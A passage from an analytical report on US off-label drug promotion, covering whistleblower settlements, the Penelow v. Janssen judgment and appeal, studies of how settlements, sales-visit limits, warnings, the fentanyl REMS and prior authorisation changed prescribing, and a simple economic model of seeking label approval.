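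The counts are also a poor measure of how common each practice was across the industry, though the study is better evidence of the range of practices. Nine of the 18 cases produced 32 of the 41 complaints, and eight complaints were about Pfizer alone, so a practice at one large company could be counted many times. The study did not include companies that no one had reported.

Kesselheim and colleagues think regulators would struggle to discover much of this conduct on their own, because sales representatives often promoted off-label uses in private conversations at doctors' offices. British experience gives this view some support. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* examined 74 cases from 2003 to 2012 before the UK drug industry's own complaints body. Rival companies brought 42 of them and health professionals 16. Only one began with the body's own monitoring,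 and none with a complaint from the government's medicines regulator.

Company staff made up about nine-tenths of the American whistleblowers but brought very few of the British complaints. The samples are not directly comparable, because the American one contained only whistleblower suits, which reward insiders and which rival companies have much less reason to bring. But both suggest that the authorities depend heavily on others having a reason to report.

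### The largest settlements

The 16 settlements in the American study totaled $7.9 billion, and almost half of that came from Eli Lilly and Pfizer in 2009. Three more settlements of over a billion dollars followed in 2012 and 2013. The table gives the main terms that the Justice Department announced for all five. Criminal amounts include fines and forfeited money.

| Company and year | Main off-label conduct | Other conduct covered | Criminal | Civil | Total |
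|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly, 2009 | The antipsychotic Zyprexa for dementia and other conditions in older people | None of significance | $615 million | Up to $800 million | $1.4 billion |
| Pfizer, 2009 | The painkiller Bextra for unapproved pain and at unapproved doses, and three other drugs | Kickbacks to doctors | $1.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Abbott, 2012 | The epilepsy drug Depakote for agitation in dementia and for schizophrenia | Kickbacks to doctors and pharmacies | $700 million | $800 million | $1.5 billion |
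| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | The antidepressants Paxil for children and Wellbutrin for weight loss, and three other drugs | Kickbacks, withheld safety data, misleading safety claims and misreported prices | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson, 2013 | The antipsychotic Risperdal for dementia and for children, and two other drugs | Kickbacks to doctors and to a pharmacy company | $485 million | $1.7 billion | $2.2 billion |

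The totals overstate what companies paid for off-label promotion. In GlaxoSmithKline's case, about $1.2 billion of the $3 billion concerned the safety of its diabetes drug Avandia and the prices it reported to Medicaid. The remaining $1.8 billion covered both off-label promotion and kickbacks. Johnson & Johnson's total included $149 million for alleged kickbacks to Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes. The other settlements do not list a separate amount for kickbacks.

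These sums were large, but the drugs earned much more. Warner-Lambert paid $430 million over Neurontin, about two months of the drug's worldwide sales, which were roughly $2.7 billion in 2003. Lilly's payment equaled three to four months of sales of Zyprexa, which brought in about $4.7 billion in 2008. The market research company IMS Health put sales of Paxil, Wellbutrin and Avandia at about $28 billion over the years the GlaxoSmithKline settlement covered. The $3 billion settlement was about 11% of that.

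Such comparisons make the penalties look smaller than they were, because much of the revenue came from approved uses and revenue is not profit. Whether off-label promotion paid off depends on how much profit it added and how likely a company was to be caught, and neither figure is public. But most gabapentin use was off-label, and if promotion produced even a modest part of that use, Warner-Lambert could have recovered the cost of the settlement within a few years.

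Several companies settled more than once. Novartis appears twice in the study's list of cases for 2010 alone, over different drugs. Pfizer paid $2.3 billion five years after the Neurontin settlement, and prosecutors said it had been breaking the same laws with other drugs while negotiating over Neurontin. The government can bar a company convicted of health care fraud from selling to Medicare and Medicaid, but barring Pfizer would also have deprived patients of its drugs. A subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2009, and Pfizer stayed in both programmes.

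### A $1.64 billion judgment over two HIV drugs

Almost all of these cases settled, so courts had few chances to decide how far the False Claims Act reaches. That changed with a suit that Jessica Penelow and Christine Brancaccio filed in 2012 against Janssen Products, part of Johnson & Johnson, over two HIV drugs, Prezista and Intelence. The Justice Department declined to take over the case.

Janssen Products (2025), in its opening appeal brief, lists the four messages the women objected to. Sales staff allegedly:

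- described Prezista as "lipid neutral" or "lipid friendly", although its label lists raised blood fats as a possible side effect;
- promoted Prezista for patients who had never taken HIV drugs, before the FDA approved that use in October 2008;
- promoted Intelence for the same kind of patient, which the FDA had not approved;
- promoted Intelence as a once-a-day drug, although the label specified two doses a day.

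After a six-week trial in 2024, a jury found that the promotion had caused 159,574 false claims and had cost the federal government $120,004,736. It rejected a separate allegation that Janssen had paid kickbacks to doctors. The trial judge, Zahid Quraishi, in *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products, LP* (2025), upheld the federal verdict in March 2025 but threw out a further $30 million for the states, because the whistleblowers had presented no evidence about the states' own laws. He then tripled the federal damages, as the Act requires, and added a penalty of $8,000 for each claim:

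damages: 3 × $120,004,736 = $360,014,208

penalties: 159,574 × $8,000 = $1,276,592,000

total: $1,636,606,208

The average false claim had cost the government about $752, but Janssen owed about $10,256 for it, mostly in penalties. The law in force at the time set penalties of $5,500 to $11,000 per claim, so even the minimum penalties would have totaled about $878 million. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* reports that the award was almost a quarter of the more than $6.8 billion that the Justice Department counted as recovered under the Act in 2025, although Janssen was still appealing.

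Quraishi chose a penalty near the middle of the range. He thought Janssen had carried out a deliberate scheme over several years, and noted that it had already entered at least three agreements with the government over off-label marketing of other drugs. But the whistleblowers had presented no evidence that any patient was harmed, so he did not impose the maximum.

#### Whether the promotion caused the prescriptions

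The whistleblowers showed that Janssen had trained its staff to deliver the off-label messages and that the staff saw prescriptions rise afterwards, though they did not trace individual prescriptions to individual sales visits. Their damages expert, Israel Shaked, found much higher rates of off-label prescribing among doctors who had received the messages than among doctors whom Janssen had not contacted.

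This comparison has a weakness similar to that of the Quebec study of side effects. Sales representatives choose which doctors to visit, and they have good reason to choose those who already prescribe a lot, so a difference between the two groups may partly reflect that choice. The jury also seems to have had doubts, because it awarded a third or less of either amount the expert had proposed in damages ($361.9 million or $446.7 million).

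Janssen's lawyers told the jury that doctors with no connection to the company had written almost 200,000 off-label prescriptions for the drugs. If they were right, a good deal of off-label use would have occurred without promotion. Janssen Products argues that the whistleblowers had to prove that doctors would not have written the prescriptions without the marketing. The jury was instead instructed to decide whether the marketing was a "substantial factor" in causing the claims. Quraishi pointed out that Janssen had not challenged that instruction in its post-trial motions.

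#### Whether the claims were false

The most serious legal dispute is about what makes a claim false. Quraishi told the jury that a medically accepted indication was an FDA-approved use on the label that certain compendia supported, but under the statute either FDA approval or compendium support is enough. According to a post by Bexis that quotes the Justice Department's brief to the appeals court, the department considered the instruction wrong and wrote that adding "or one" after "label" would have corrected it.

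The department, which supported neither side in that brief, also disagreed with Judge Quraishi's statement in his later opinion that off-label marketing itself "violated an express condition of payment" under the government programmes. According to the department, the drug statute governs how companies market drugs, while whether Medicare pays depends on the use and the patient. Proof that a company promoted off-label uses is therefore not enough to show that the resulting claims were false.

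The missing words may have made little difference to some of the claims. An HIV specialist testified for the whistleblowers that, from 2006 to 2008, neither Prezista's label nor the recognised compendia supported its use in patients who had never taken HIV drugs. If the jury believed him, those claims would not have met the correct definition either.

Janssen has a stronger argument about the claims linked to the "lipid friendly" message, which it says were the vast majority. The FDA had approved Prezista for HIV without excluding patients with high blood fats, and the same specialist agreed that prescribing it to them was not off-label. On this account, the prescriptions were consistent with the label even though the sales message was not. When Quraishi explained why a jury could find the claims false, he cited testimony about previously untreated patients and once-daily dosing, but none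 about blood fats.

The verdict form had one entry for the number of false claims and one for federal damages, each covering all four messages. If the appeals court rejects only the lipid claims, it will have no obvious way to subtract them from the totals, and Janssen says the case would then need a new trial.

Bexis would go further than the Justice Department. He argues that whether a treatment is reasonable and necessary depends on the individual patient, so whistleblowers should have to prove each false claim separately. That would make a case with 160,000 claims nearly impossible to bring, even against a company that had deliberately promoted a worthless use. But without some check on individual claims, a company may have to pay for prescriptions that the government would have covered anyway.

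#### Whether the government cared

Janssen also argues that the marketing could not have been material, because the government has known about the allegations for more than a decade and still pays for both drugs. The Supreme Court said in a 2016 ruling that when the government actually knows of a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the violation is not material.

The whistleblowers answered that the government did not have actual knowledge during the years in question, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments In $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal*. At trial, they had also relied on the company's earlier settlements and on a former Janssen president's testimony that the government would demand its money back if it discovered it had paid for drugs sold through off-label marketing.

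Continued payment for these drugs is ambiguous evidence. Medicare requires its drug plans to cover all or nearly all approved HIV drugs because interrupting treatment is dangerous. The government could object strongly to how Janssen sold Prezista and still want patients who depended on the drug to have it.

Janssen also disputes the damages, saying that the government received something of value because patients with HIV got an effective treatment. Quraishi held that this benefit was impossible to measure and went to patients, not to the government, so Janssen had to repay the full price of every false claim. Under that approach, the amount a company owes depends on the number and cost of the uncovered prescriptions it caused, and hardly at all on whether they harmed or helped anyone.

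#### The appeal

Three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, heard the case on 18 March 2026. Mondaq reports that two of them, Paul Matey and Cindy Chung, described materiality as a matter for the jury and questioned whether Janssen was trying to make continued payment a fixed rule rather than one factor. The appeal was still pending on 22 June, according to *More Developments in the Constitutional Challenge to the False Claims Act* (Radick, 2026).

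The court must also consider whether private citizens may bring these suits. Janssen argues that the Constitution lets only the president, and officials the president can supervise, enforce federal law, which would rule out whistleblowers. The Justice Department defended whistleblower suits at the hearing. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* notes that three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about such suits. It also notes that Chung seemed more open to a narrower objection that would apply only when the government stays out of a case, as it did here.

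Radick explains that four other appeals courts had already rejected the constitutional challenge, and Law360 Healthcare Authority's *Anti-Fraud Health Weapon Survives Constitutional Fight* reports that the Eleventh Circuit has also upheld whistleblower suits. A ruling for Janssen on the constitutional question would matter well beyond the two HIV drugs. Franklin and Penelow both went ahead after the Justice Department declined to take over, so neither case could have continued as it did if courts had accepted even the narrower objection.

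### Kickbacks

Prosecutors and whistleblowers have good reason to prefer kickback cases to off-label ones. Since 2010, federal law has treated a claim that results from an illegal kickback as false, whether or not the use was on the label. The whistleblower therefore does not have to argue about whether compendia support the use, and the company would struggle to defend a cash payment as free speech.

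Two of the largest recent settlements fit this pattern. Novartis paid more than $642 million in 2020 over alleged kickbacks, and Biogen paid $900 million in 2022 over alleged payments to doctors. But two settlements do not establish that enforcement as a whole has moved away from off-label promotion, and off-label and kickback cases have often overlapped. Financial incentives for doctors were the most common marketing practice in the 41 complaints, and four of the five settlements in the table also covered kickbacks.

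Kickback claims can also be hard to prove. The jury in the Penelow case accepted the off-label claims but rejected the kickback claims. On 30 September 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled against another whistleblower, who had accused a different Janssen company of giving doctors' practices free services to boost sales of two drugs. Arnold & Porter's *A Large Evidentiary Hole* (2026) explains that she lacked evidence both that the services were unlawful payments and that the company had knowingly and willfully broken the law.

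## Before-and-after studies: which controls reduced off-label use

A settlement recovers money from a company, but off-label use falls only if doctors then prescribe differently. Researchers have measured how prescribing changed after settlements and after several other controls, including safety warnings, limits on sales visits, pharmacy checks and insurers' refusal to pay.

Many of these studies are *interrupted time series*. Researchers count prescriptions each month, fit a trend to the period before the control began, and look for a change in level or slope afterwards. This method accounts for a trend that was already under way. However, researchers cannot separate the control's effect from that of other events at about the same time, such as the launch of a rival drug, unless they also have a comparison group that was not subject to the control.

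### Lawsuits and fines

*False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use* (Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues, 2011) tracked gabapentin prescribing throughout the Neurontin case. It used claims from state programmes in Pennsylvania and New Jersey that pay for medicines for low-income people aged 65 or over. The sample was 58,817 new prescriptions up to 2005, each for a patient who had not filled a gabapentin prescription in the previous 180 days. The claims did not give the reason for a prescription, so the researchers inferred it from each patient's recent diagnoses and other drugs. They counted anyone who had a seizure disorder or took another anticonvulsant as an epilepsy patient, which probably understates off-label use.

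Off-label use grew faster after the whistleblower filed his sealed complaint in August 1996, and it kept growing at about the same pace after a judge unsealed the complaint in January 2000. The growth reversed only after the settlement in May 2004. The researchers had expected it to slow after the filing, because the company soon knew that it was under investigation, and again after the unsealing. The table gives the trend in new users per 10,000 enrollees, with the last column calculated from the changes in slope that the paper reports.

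| Reason for prescribing | Change per quarter, January 2000 to May 2004 | Change per quarter after the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric disorders (off-label) | +8.7 | −6.2 |
| Nerve pain (off-label) | +9.6 | −4.6 |
| Epilepsy (on-label) | +0.9 | −2.0 |

The number of patients starting gabapentin off-label fell by more than the number starting it for epilepsy, but from a much higher level. At the time of the settlement, about five times as many patients were starting the drug for nerve pain or psychiatric disorders as for epilepsy. Proportionally, epilepsy use fell at least about as fast. If the settlement had worked by ending promotion of unapproved uses, epilepsy patients should have been largely unaffected. Kesselheim and colleagues suggest that the publicity may have discouraged doctors and patients from using the drug for any condition, which would be bad for people whose epilepsy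 it controlled.

The settlement may not have caused the fall. Generic gabapentin reached the market around the same time, and in late 2004 the FDA approved two other drugs, pregabalin and duloxetine, for nerve pain from diabetes. The Pennsylvania programme had also temporarily expanded its enrolment in November 2003, which changed the study population. The researchers had no comparison group to account for these changes, and they describe their evidence that the settlement deterred off-label use as weak.

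The growth before the settlement also has several possible explanations. The company may have continued to promote the drug, since the off-label revenue was far larger than the eventual penalty. Or it may have stopped, and doctors kept prescribing the drug off-label out of habit. Promotion may never have made much difference, but Kesselheim and colleagues think this unlikely because many other studies have found that marketing affects prescribing.

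In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of the Gabapentin Off-Label Marketing Lawsuit*, Chace, Zhang and colleagues (2012) found an earlier fall among patients with bipolar disorder. They examined claims from 2001 to 2005 for 3,004 patients covered by both Medicare and Medicaid. They date the start of the lawsuit to March 2002, when newspapers began to cover it, so they were measuring the effect of publicity. Gabapentin's share of anticonvulsant prescriptions had been steady at around 21% to 22%, but it began to fall that spring and reached 15.4% by the end of 2005.

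These patients' doctors had another reason to stop prescribing gabapentin, because two randomised trials published in 2000 had found it no better than placebo for bipolar disorder. That may be why its share fell among these patients while new psychiatric use was still growing among older people in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

The patients' total use of anticonvulsants rose by 13%, and spending on the drugs rose by 74%. Lamotrigine, which had no approval for bipolar disorder until June 2003, rose from 2.5% of anticonvulsant prescriptions to 13.5%. Three other drugs with neither approval nor good evidence for the condition also kept gaining share after the publicity began. Chace and colleagues conclude that the lawsuit did not lead doctors to reduce off-label prescribing within this class of drugs. They estimate the extra spending at more than $200 million nationally, about half the settlement.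 That figure is doubtful because it extrapolates from some of the sickest patients to everyone with bipolar disorder.

The $1.4 billion settlement over Zyprexa, Eli Lilly's brand of olanzapine, allowed a comparison between states. Thirty-two states had joined the federal investigation, others had pursued Lilly on their own, and six had taken no action. Wang, Studdert and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing*, identified 25,471 new adult users of olanzapine in a large commercial insurer's records.

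In the states that joined the federal case, new off-label use had been falling by about 1.8% a month before the settlement in January 2009. Afterwards it was almost flat, rising by 0.2% a month. The other two groups of states had no significant change. Separate state settlements of $13 million to $45 million had no clear effect either, though that analysis included only 408 off-label patients and could easily have missed an effect.

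A state that took no part in the case is a poor comparison group, because its doctors could also read about the settlement in the newspapers. The insurer's records are also a poor match for the misconduct, because Lilly had promoted Zyprexa for dementia in older people, most of whom have Medicare, while the study covered a commercially insured population. And the government's charges concerned promotion between 1999 and 2005. If Lilly had largely stopped before the 2009 settlement, the settlement could have done little to reduce promotion.

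Wang and colleagues note that large penalties might still discourage other companies, an effect that a study of one drug cannot detect. For gabapentin, any effect of the lawsuit was temporary or very small compared with the growth in prescriptions since 2010. Some of the later use was also risky. *Off-Label Psychiatric Use of Gabapentin Found to Be Frequent, Risky* (Psychiatric News, 2021) reports that nearly 60% of gabapentin patients in the 2011–2016 survey also took drugs that depress the central nervous system, a combination the FDA has since warned against.

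### Limits on sales visits

In the 2000s some American teaching hospitals began to restrict *detailing*, the industry's term for sales representatives' visits to promote drugs to doctors. *Restrictions on pharmaceutical detailing reduced off-label prescribing of antidepressants and antipsychotics* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2014) examined how prescribing for children changed at 31 of these hospitals. According to Fierce Pharma's *Do reps push drugs off label?*, the data covered paediatricians and child psychiatrists from January 2006 to June 2009.

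The effects depended on whether companies were promoting the drug, as Larkin and colleagues report:

| Type of drug | Off-label prescriptions | On-label prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted | −11% | −34% |
| Not promoted | +35% | +14% |

The Incidental Economist, a blog on health policy, argues that these results justify restricting sales visits. The 11% fall does suggest that representatives had been encouraging unapproved uses in children, which the law forbids. But doctors also wrote more off-label prescriptions for drugs that nobody was promoting, and the percentages alone do not show whether the total went down. Let P be the number of off-label prescriptions for promoted drugs before the restrictions, and N the number for the others. The total changes by

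−0.11P + 0.35N

and this is negative only if P is more than about 3.2 times N. Otherwise the restrictions increased off-label prescribing overall. They may still have saved money, because companies mostly promote brand-name drugs and leave cheap generics alone.

Approved use of promoted drugs fell about three times as much, in percentage terms, as unapproved use. This makes sense because the rule keeps sales representatives out of the building regardless of what they planned to discuss.

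A larger study in 2017 had a better comparison group but did not focus on off-label use. It compared doctors at 19 academic medical centres in five states that restricted direct marketing with similar doctors whose employers did not, across eight classes of drug, according to the National Institute of Mental Health's *Prescribing patterns change following direct marketing restrictions*. MDedge reports that promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3% before the restrictions and lost 1.67 percentage points, a relative fall of 8.7%. Unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points. Ian Larkin, who helped lead both studies, told MDedge that the design could not definitively prove cause and effect, but that it provided the best evidence possible without a randomised trial.

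However, one study that looked only at psychiatrists found no association between such policies and antipsychotic prescribing. There is also some evidence that doctors who seldom see sales representatives respond more slowly to new findings about a drug, including unfavorable ones, so restrictions may delay some useful information.

### The 2005 warning about antipsychotics in dementia

In 2005 the FDA warned doctors that newer antipsychotics increase the risk of death in older people with dementia. It put the warning in a box on the label, where it places its most prominent safety warnings. Treating dementia with these drugs was already off-label, so the warning did not change what doctors were allowed to prescribe.

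*Off-Label Prescribing of Psychotropic Medication, 2005–2013* found that antipsychotic use for dementia and related disorders fell by 4.6 percentage points over those years. The paper attributes this and several similar declines to boxed warnings and evidence of side effects. This explanation is plausible, but the data begin in the year of the warning, so they cannot show whether use was already falling.

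The Zyprexa study provides some indirect evidence that safety news reduces off-label use more than settlements do. If new off-label use fell by 1.8% a month for the 54 months before the settlement, it fell by about 60% in total, compared with about 30% for approved uses. Wang and colleagues think the decline may be explained by growing evidence of diabetes, stroke and death among patients on antipsychotics, which culminated in the 2005 warning. Most of the patients in the study were probably too young to have dementia, so the warning could have affected them only by making doctors more cautious about the drug in general.

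A warning also has to reach prescribers. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, some doctors still thought the FDA had approved quetiapine for agitation in dementia.

Warnings can discourage approved uses too. *Off-Label Prescribing of Psychotropic Medication* links boxed warnings and side effects to a fall of 5.6 percentage points in the use of antidepressants for depression, which the FDA approved them to treat. During the same years, use of antipsychotics for depression rose by 8.3 points after the FDA expanded their labels, so some patients may have moved to a drug with more serious side effects.

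### Certified prescribers and the fentanyl programme

A REMS can control access to a drug directly, much as an AI developer might offer a capability only to approved customers. The best-documented test of this approach is fast-acting fentanyl, a very powerful opioid given as lozenges, tablets and sprays and absorbed through the lining of the mouth. The FDA approved these products only for sudden flares of cancer pain in people who are *opioid-tolerant*, meaning they have taken a substantial daily dose of another opioid, such as 60 mg of oral morphine, for at least a week. In anyone else, a single dose can fatally slow breathing.

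The FDA approved the programme in December 2011, and it worked roughly as follows:

1. The doctor reads training material on the approved use and the risks, certifies that they understand it, and enrols.
2. The pharmacy certifies and enrols too.
3. The doctor and patient sign an agreement about the risks and the meaning of opioid tolerance.
4. The pharmacy dispenses the drug.
5. The manufacturers, acting as a group, report to the FDA on how well the programme is working and investigate doctors who break the rules. They can remove a doctor from the programme.

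*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme's first five years, obtained through a freedom of information request. In surveys, most doctors knew the main rule, that the drugs were only for opioid-tolerant patients. After a year, only 11.6% wrongly said they could prescribe them to other patients. But insurance claims in the fourth annual report showed that 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%, were not opioid-tolerant. A year later the figure was between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

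These percentages may be somewhat too high, because a patient who paid cash for another opioid would appear in the claims as having taken none. The FDA asked the manufacturers to check their method. The surveys of what doctors knew are even weaker evidence, because only 5.8% of the doctors contacted replied before the manufacturers closed the surveys, and those who replied may have been unusually conscientious.

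Some of the failure came from a change to the agreement, which originally required the doctor to state, "My patient is opioid tolerant." After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgment too much, the FDA replaced that sentence with one confirming that the doctor understood what opioid tolerance means. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version for a patient who had never taken an opioid.

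The manufacturers also barely enforced the programme. They were supposed to look for doctors who prescribed to patients without tolerance, and could deactivate those doctors. From the second year on, they reported that their monitoring had found no such prescriptions, even while their own claims analysis was identifying thousands of such patients. No doctor was reported to have lost access for inappropriate prescribing. The companies had little reason to look hard, since removing a doctor meant losing a customer. In its five-year review, the FDA concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal.

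Prescribing to patients without tolerance is contraindicated, while prescribing for other kinds of pain is off-label. The programme did not prevent off-label prescribing either. In the fourth-year survey, 34.2% of doctors said they prescribed the drugs for long-term pain not caused by cancer. By the fifth year, nearly half the patients surveyed believed the FDA had approved this use.

Unlike the assessment by Rollman and colleagues, a study of Medicare claims from 2010 to 2014 included a period before the programme for comparison. *REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Found to Be Inadequate* (Psychiatric News, 2019) reports that prescriptions in the study fell by 26.7% in the year after the programme took effect, then rose by 2% a month, a pace that would reverse the fall in about 16 months. By the end of the study, prescribing had nearly returned to its earlier level. Fewer doctors were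 prescribing the drugs, so those who remained must have been prescribing more. Over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions were for patients without cancer.

By contrast, prescriptions for patients without known opioid tolerance dropped by 22.5% and then kept falling by about 2% a month, which would roughly halve them by the end of 2014. The programme may therefore have reduced the most dangerous kind of use in older patients while leaving much other off-label use in place. The Medicare figures are more encouraging than the manufacturers' claims analysis, but the two covered different patients in different years.

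In March 2019 the FDA tightened the rules for outpatients. Doctors had to document opioid tolerance with every prescription, and pharmacies could not dispense without that evidence. The agency also required a patient registry to track overdoses and other serious harm. None of these changes required a cancer diagnosis.

Some programmes are stricter because they require a test result. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, and thalidomide can both cause severe birth defects, so patients who could become pregnant need a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy can dispense either drug. A test is harder to treat as a formality than a signed statement of understanding. But it only protects against birth defects, and a patient who tests negative can still receive the drug for an off-label use.

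### Refusing to pay

Under *prior authorisation*, an insurer pays for a drug only if it approves the prescription in advance. The doctor can still prescribe the drug without approval, but the patient may have to pay the full price. The doctor has to give a reason for the prescription, so the insurer learns what the drug is for, which an ordinary American prescription does not include.

Florida's Medicaid programme introduced prior authorisation for gabapentin. Kesselheim and colleagues cite a study of its enrollees with bipolar disorder. Prescriptions stopped rising steeply after the two negative trials appeared and marketing to psychiatrists stopped, but they stayed high until the state required prior authorisation, and then fell by 45%. This is a much larger effect than any study found for the Neurontin lawsuit, although the Florida study had no comparison state either.

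In July 2008 Florida introduced a similar rule for antipsychotics in children under six. Child psychiatrists reviewed each request using criteria written by a panel of local experts. *Impact of the Florida Medicaid Prior-Authorization Program on Use of Antipsychotics* analysed 1,424 new applications over 11 quarters. Applications fell 35%, from 124 in the first quarter to 81 in the last. The decline was uneven, with a 29% rise in one quarter. Since there were no applications before the rule, the study could not measure the rule's initial effect, which may have been larger. It also had no comparison group.

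Doctors also became steadily more likely to name extreme irritability in their applications as the symptom they wanted to treat, with the odds rising by about 41% each quarter. "Irritability" is the word in the FDA's approval of two antipsychotics for older children with autism. Doctors may have learned which wording would succeed, so the applications probably became a less reliable guide to actual use. The odds of an application for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which the FDA has approved no antipsychotic for children of any age, did not fall significantly.

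The rule may have discouraged the best-qualified doctors from applying. Over time, child psychiatrists submitted a smaller share of applications, and general psychiatrists, neurologists and paediatricians a larger share. The study could not show whether child psychiatrists had switched to other treatments or stopped seeing these patients, and it did not measure the children's outcomes.

Payment rules need not follow the label, and they often have more to do with cost. *Effects of Prior Authorization on Medication Discontinuation Among Medicaid Beneficiaries* describes how Maine's Medicaid programme began in July 2003 to require permission for new prescriptions of several drugs used in bipolar disorder. The list included gabapentin, which had no approval for the condition. It also included olanzapine, which the FDA had approved for certain types of bipolar disorder in 2000, and lamotrigine,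 which it had approved for long-term treatment only the month before. Doctors needed permission for new prescriptions of the last two even when they followed the label.

Broader comparisons between states suggest that prior authorization rules reduce spending. *Prior authorization of atypicals cuts all antipsychotic use*, published in Drug Topics, describes a study of 30 state Medicaid programmes. Spending on antipsychotics rose from $82 to $169 per enrollee between 1999 and 2005, but it grew more slowly in the 11 states that had restricted the newer drugs. The spending figures combine approved and unapproved uses, so they cannot show how much off-label use the restrictions prevented.

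### Extending the label

Companies and regulators can also reduce off-label use by testing a common off-label use and, if the results are good, adding it to the label. Leakage then falls even if doctors prescribe as before, because that use now counts as assured.

Congress has used both a reward and a requirement to push companies to study their drugs in children. A 1997 law offered six extra months of market protection to companies that ran paediatric studies the FDA had asked for, and a 2003 law allowed the agency to require such studies for many drugs. The FDA adds the results to the label whether or not the drug worked.

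Doctors seem to respond to favourable label changes. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of private insurance claims in New Hampshire from 2009 to 2011, covering 33 drugs that the FDA had previously approved only for adults. Before the label changed, prescribing to children closely followed the adult trend. After a favourable paediatric label, the drug's market share among children rose by an average of 12%, with no such change among adults. The comparison with adults makes this one of the stronger designs, because a new competitor or a price change would usually affect both groups.

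Other studies mostly found similar results. *Off-Label Prescribing of Psychotropic Medication* found that expanded labels were associated with a 3.4-percentage-point increase in both the use of antidepressants for anxiety and the use of antipsychotics for bipolar disorder. But Kesselheim and colleagues found no significant change in the growth rate of gabapentin use for shingles pain after the FDA approved that use in 2002.

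Approving one drug for a condition can also draw patients away from unapproved drugs. In the study by Chace and colleagues, the three unapproved anticonvulsants had been gaining about 0.43 percentage points of market share a month, and the publicity about Neurontin did not change that. After the FDA approved lamotrigine for bipolar disorder, their monthly gain fell by 0.41 points, to almost nothing.

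The paediatric laws have not made off-label prescribing to children rare. Its share of drug orders at American office visits was higher in 2012–2015 than in 2006–2008, well after both laws had taken effect. Trials take years and each covers one drug and age group, while doctors can start a new off-label use immediately.

France introduced an intermediate approach in 2012. Its regulator can temporarily recommend an off-label use while doctors register patients and collect data. Wang and colleagues report that doctors registered only a small fraction of the patients who received drugs this way, so the scheme produced much less evidence than intended.

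The table sets these controls side by side. The figures measure different things in different patients, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Control | Where it acts | Measured effect | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and settlement over Neurontin | Seller | Off-label use grew until the settlement, then fell; other causes are possible | New use for epilepsy fell too |
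| Settlement over Zyprexa | Seller | No fall in off-label use | No fall in approved use |
| Limits on sales visits | Contact between seller and doctor | Off-label prescriptions to children fell 11% for promoted drugs and rose 35% for others | Approved prescriptions of promoted drugs fell 34% |
| Boxed warning on antipsychotics in dementia | Doctor's knowledge | Use in dementia fell 4.6 points from 2005 to 2013, partly for other reasons | Not measured; boxed warnings on other drugs may have discouraged approved uses |
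| Fentanyl REMS | Prescribing and dispensing | Prescriptions fell 26.7%, then returned nearly to their earlier level | Certification for every doctor, pharmacy and patient; complaints about limits on clinical judgment |
| Prior authorisation | Payment | Gabapentin prescriptions for bipolar disorder fell 45%; applications for antipsychotics in young children fell 35% | Some approved uses need permission; child psychiatrists submitted a smaller share of applications |
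| New approved use | Label | Market share among children rose about 12% after a favourable label | Patients wait for the trials |

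## Economic theory: why a narrow approval invites wider use

Companies rarely apply to add a use to a drug's label, often because they have little to gain. Doctors can already prescribe the drug for that use, so the company gains only the sales it would not have made without the second approval.

### The seller's choice

For each further use of a drug it already sells, a company can pay for trials and apply for approval, or it can leave the use off-label and keep selling the drug. Dubois, Gentry and Tunçel (2026), in *Strategic Submissions*, describe this choice in words. The small model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It has four quantities:

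- V is the profit from the wider uses if the FDA approves them, before the cost of the evidence.
- C is the cost of the evidence.
- L is the fraction of V that the company would earn without approval, from off-label prescriptions.
- E is the penalty the company can expect for promoting the unapproved uses, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

With approval the company earns V − C, and without it L × V − E. Seeking approval therefore pays only if

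(1 − L) × V + E > C

L measures profit, so it is different from leakage, which measures use.

Let V be $500 million, C $100 million and E zero:

| | L = 0.5 | L = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with approval | $400 million | $400 million |
| Profit without approval | $250 million | $450 million |
| Better choice for the company | Seek approval | Leave the uses off-label |

The company switches at L = 0.8. At L = 0.9, approval would be worthwhile only if the expected penalty exceeded $50 million. If the penalty were $500 million, the chance of having to pay it would need to be more than 10%. The developer of a narrowly assured AI system would face a similar choice each time customers found a new use for it.

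The $100 million for evidence is plausible but on the high side. Kao (2017), in *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Off-Label Uses*, cites estimates of $11.5 million to $52.9 million for a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing. According to a study that Dubois and colleagues cite, the median use approved between 2005 and 2012 rested on two main trials of effectiveness. Two trials would therefore cost $23 million to $106 million. If the cost of evidence, C, were only $30 million, approval would pay even at L = 0.9.

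The formula overstates how useful penalties are, because the law punishes promotion, not sales. A company that says nothing about the wider uses can bring E close to zero, though its L then falls to whatever doctors prescribe without encouragement. If promotion would raise L from 0.5 to 0.9, an expected penalty above $50 million makes approval the best option, since silence would earn only $250 million. But if L would be 0.85 even without promotion, silence earns $425 million. That is more than the $400 million from approval, so no penalty for promotion can make approval the best option.

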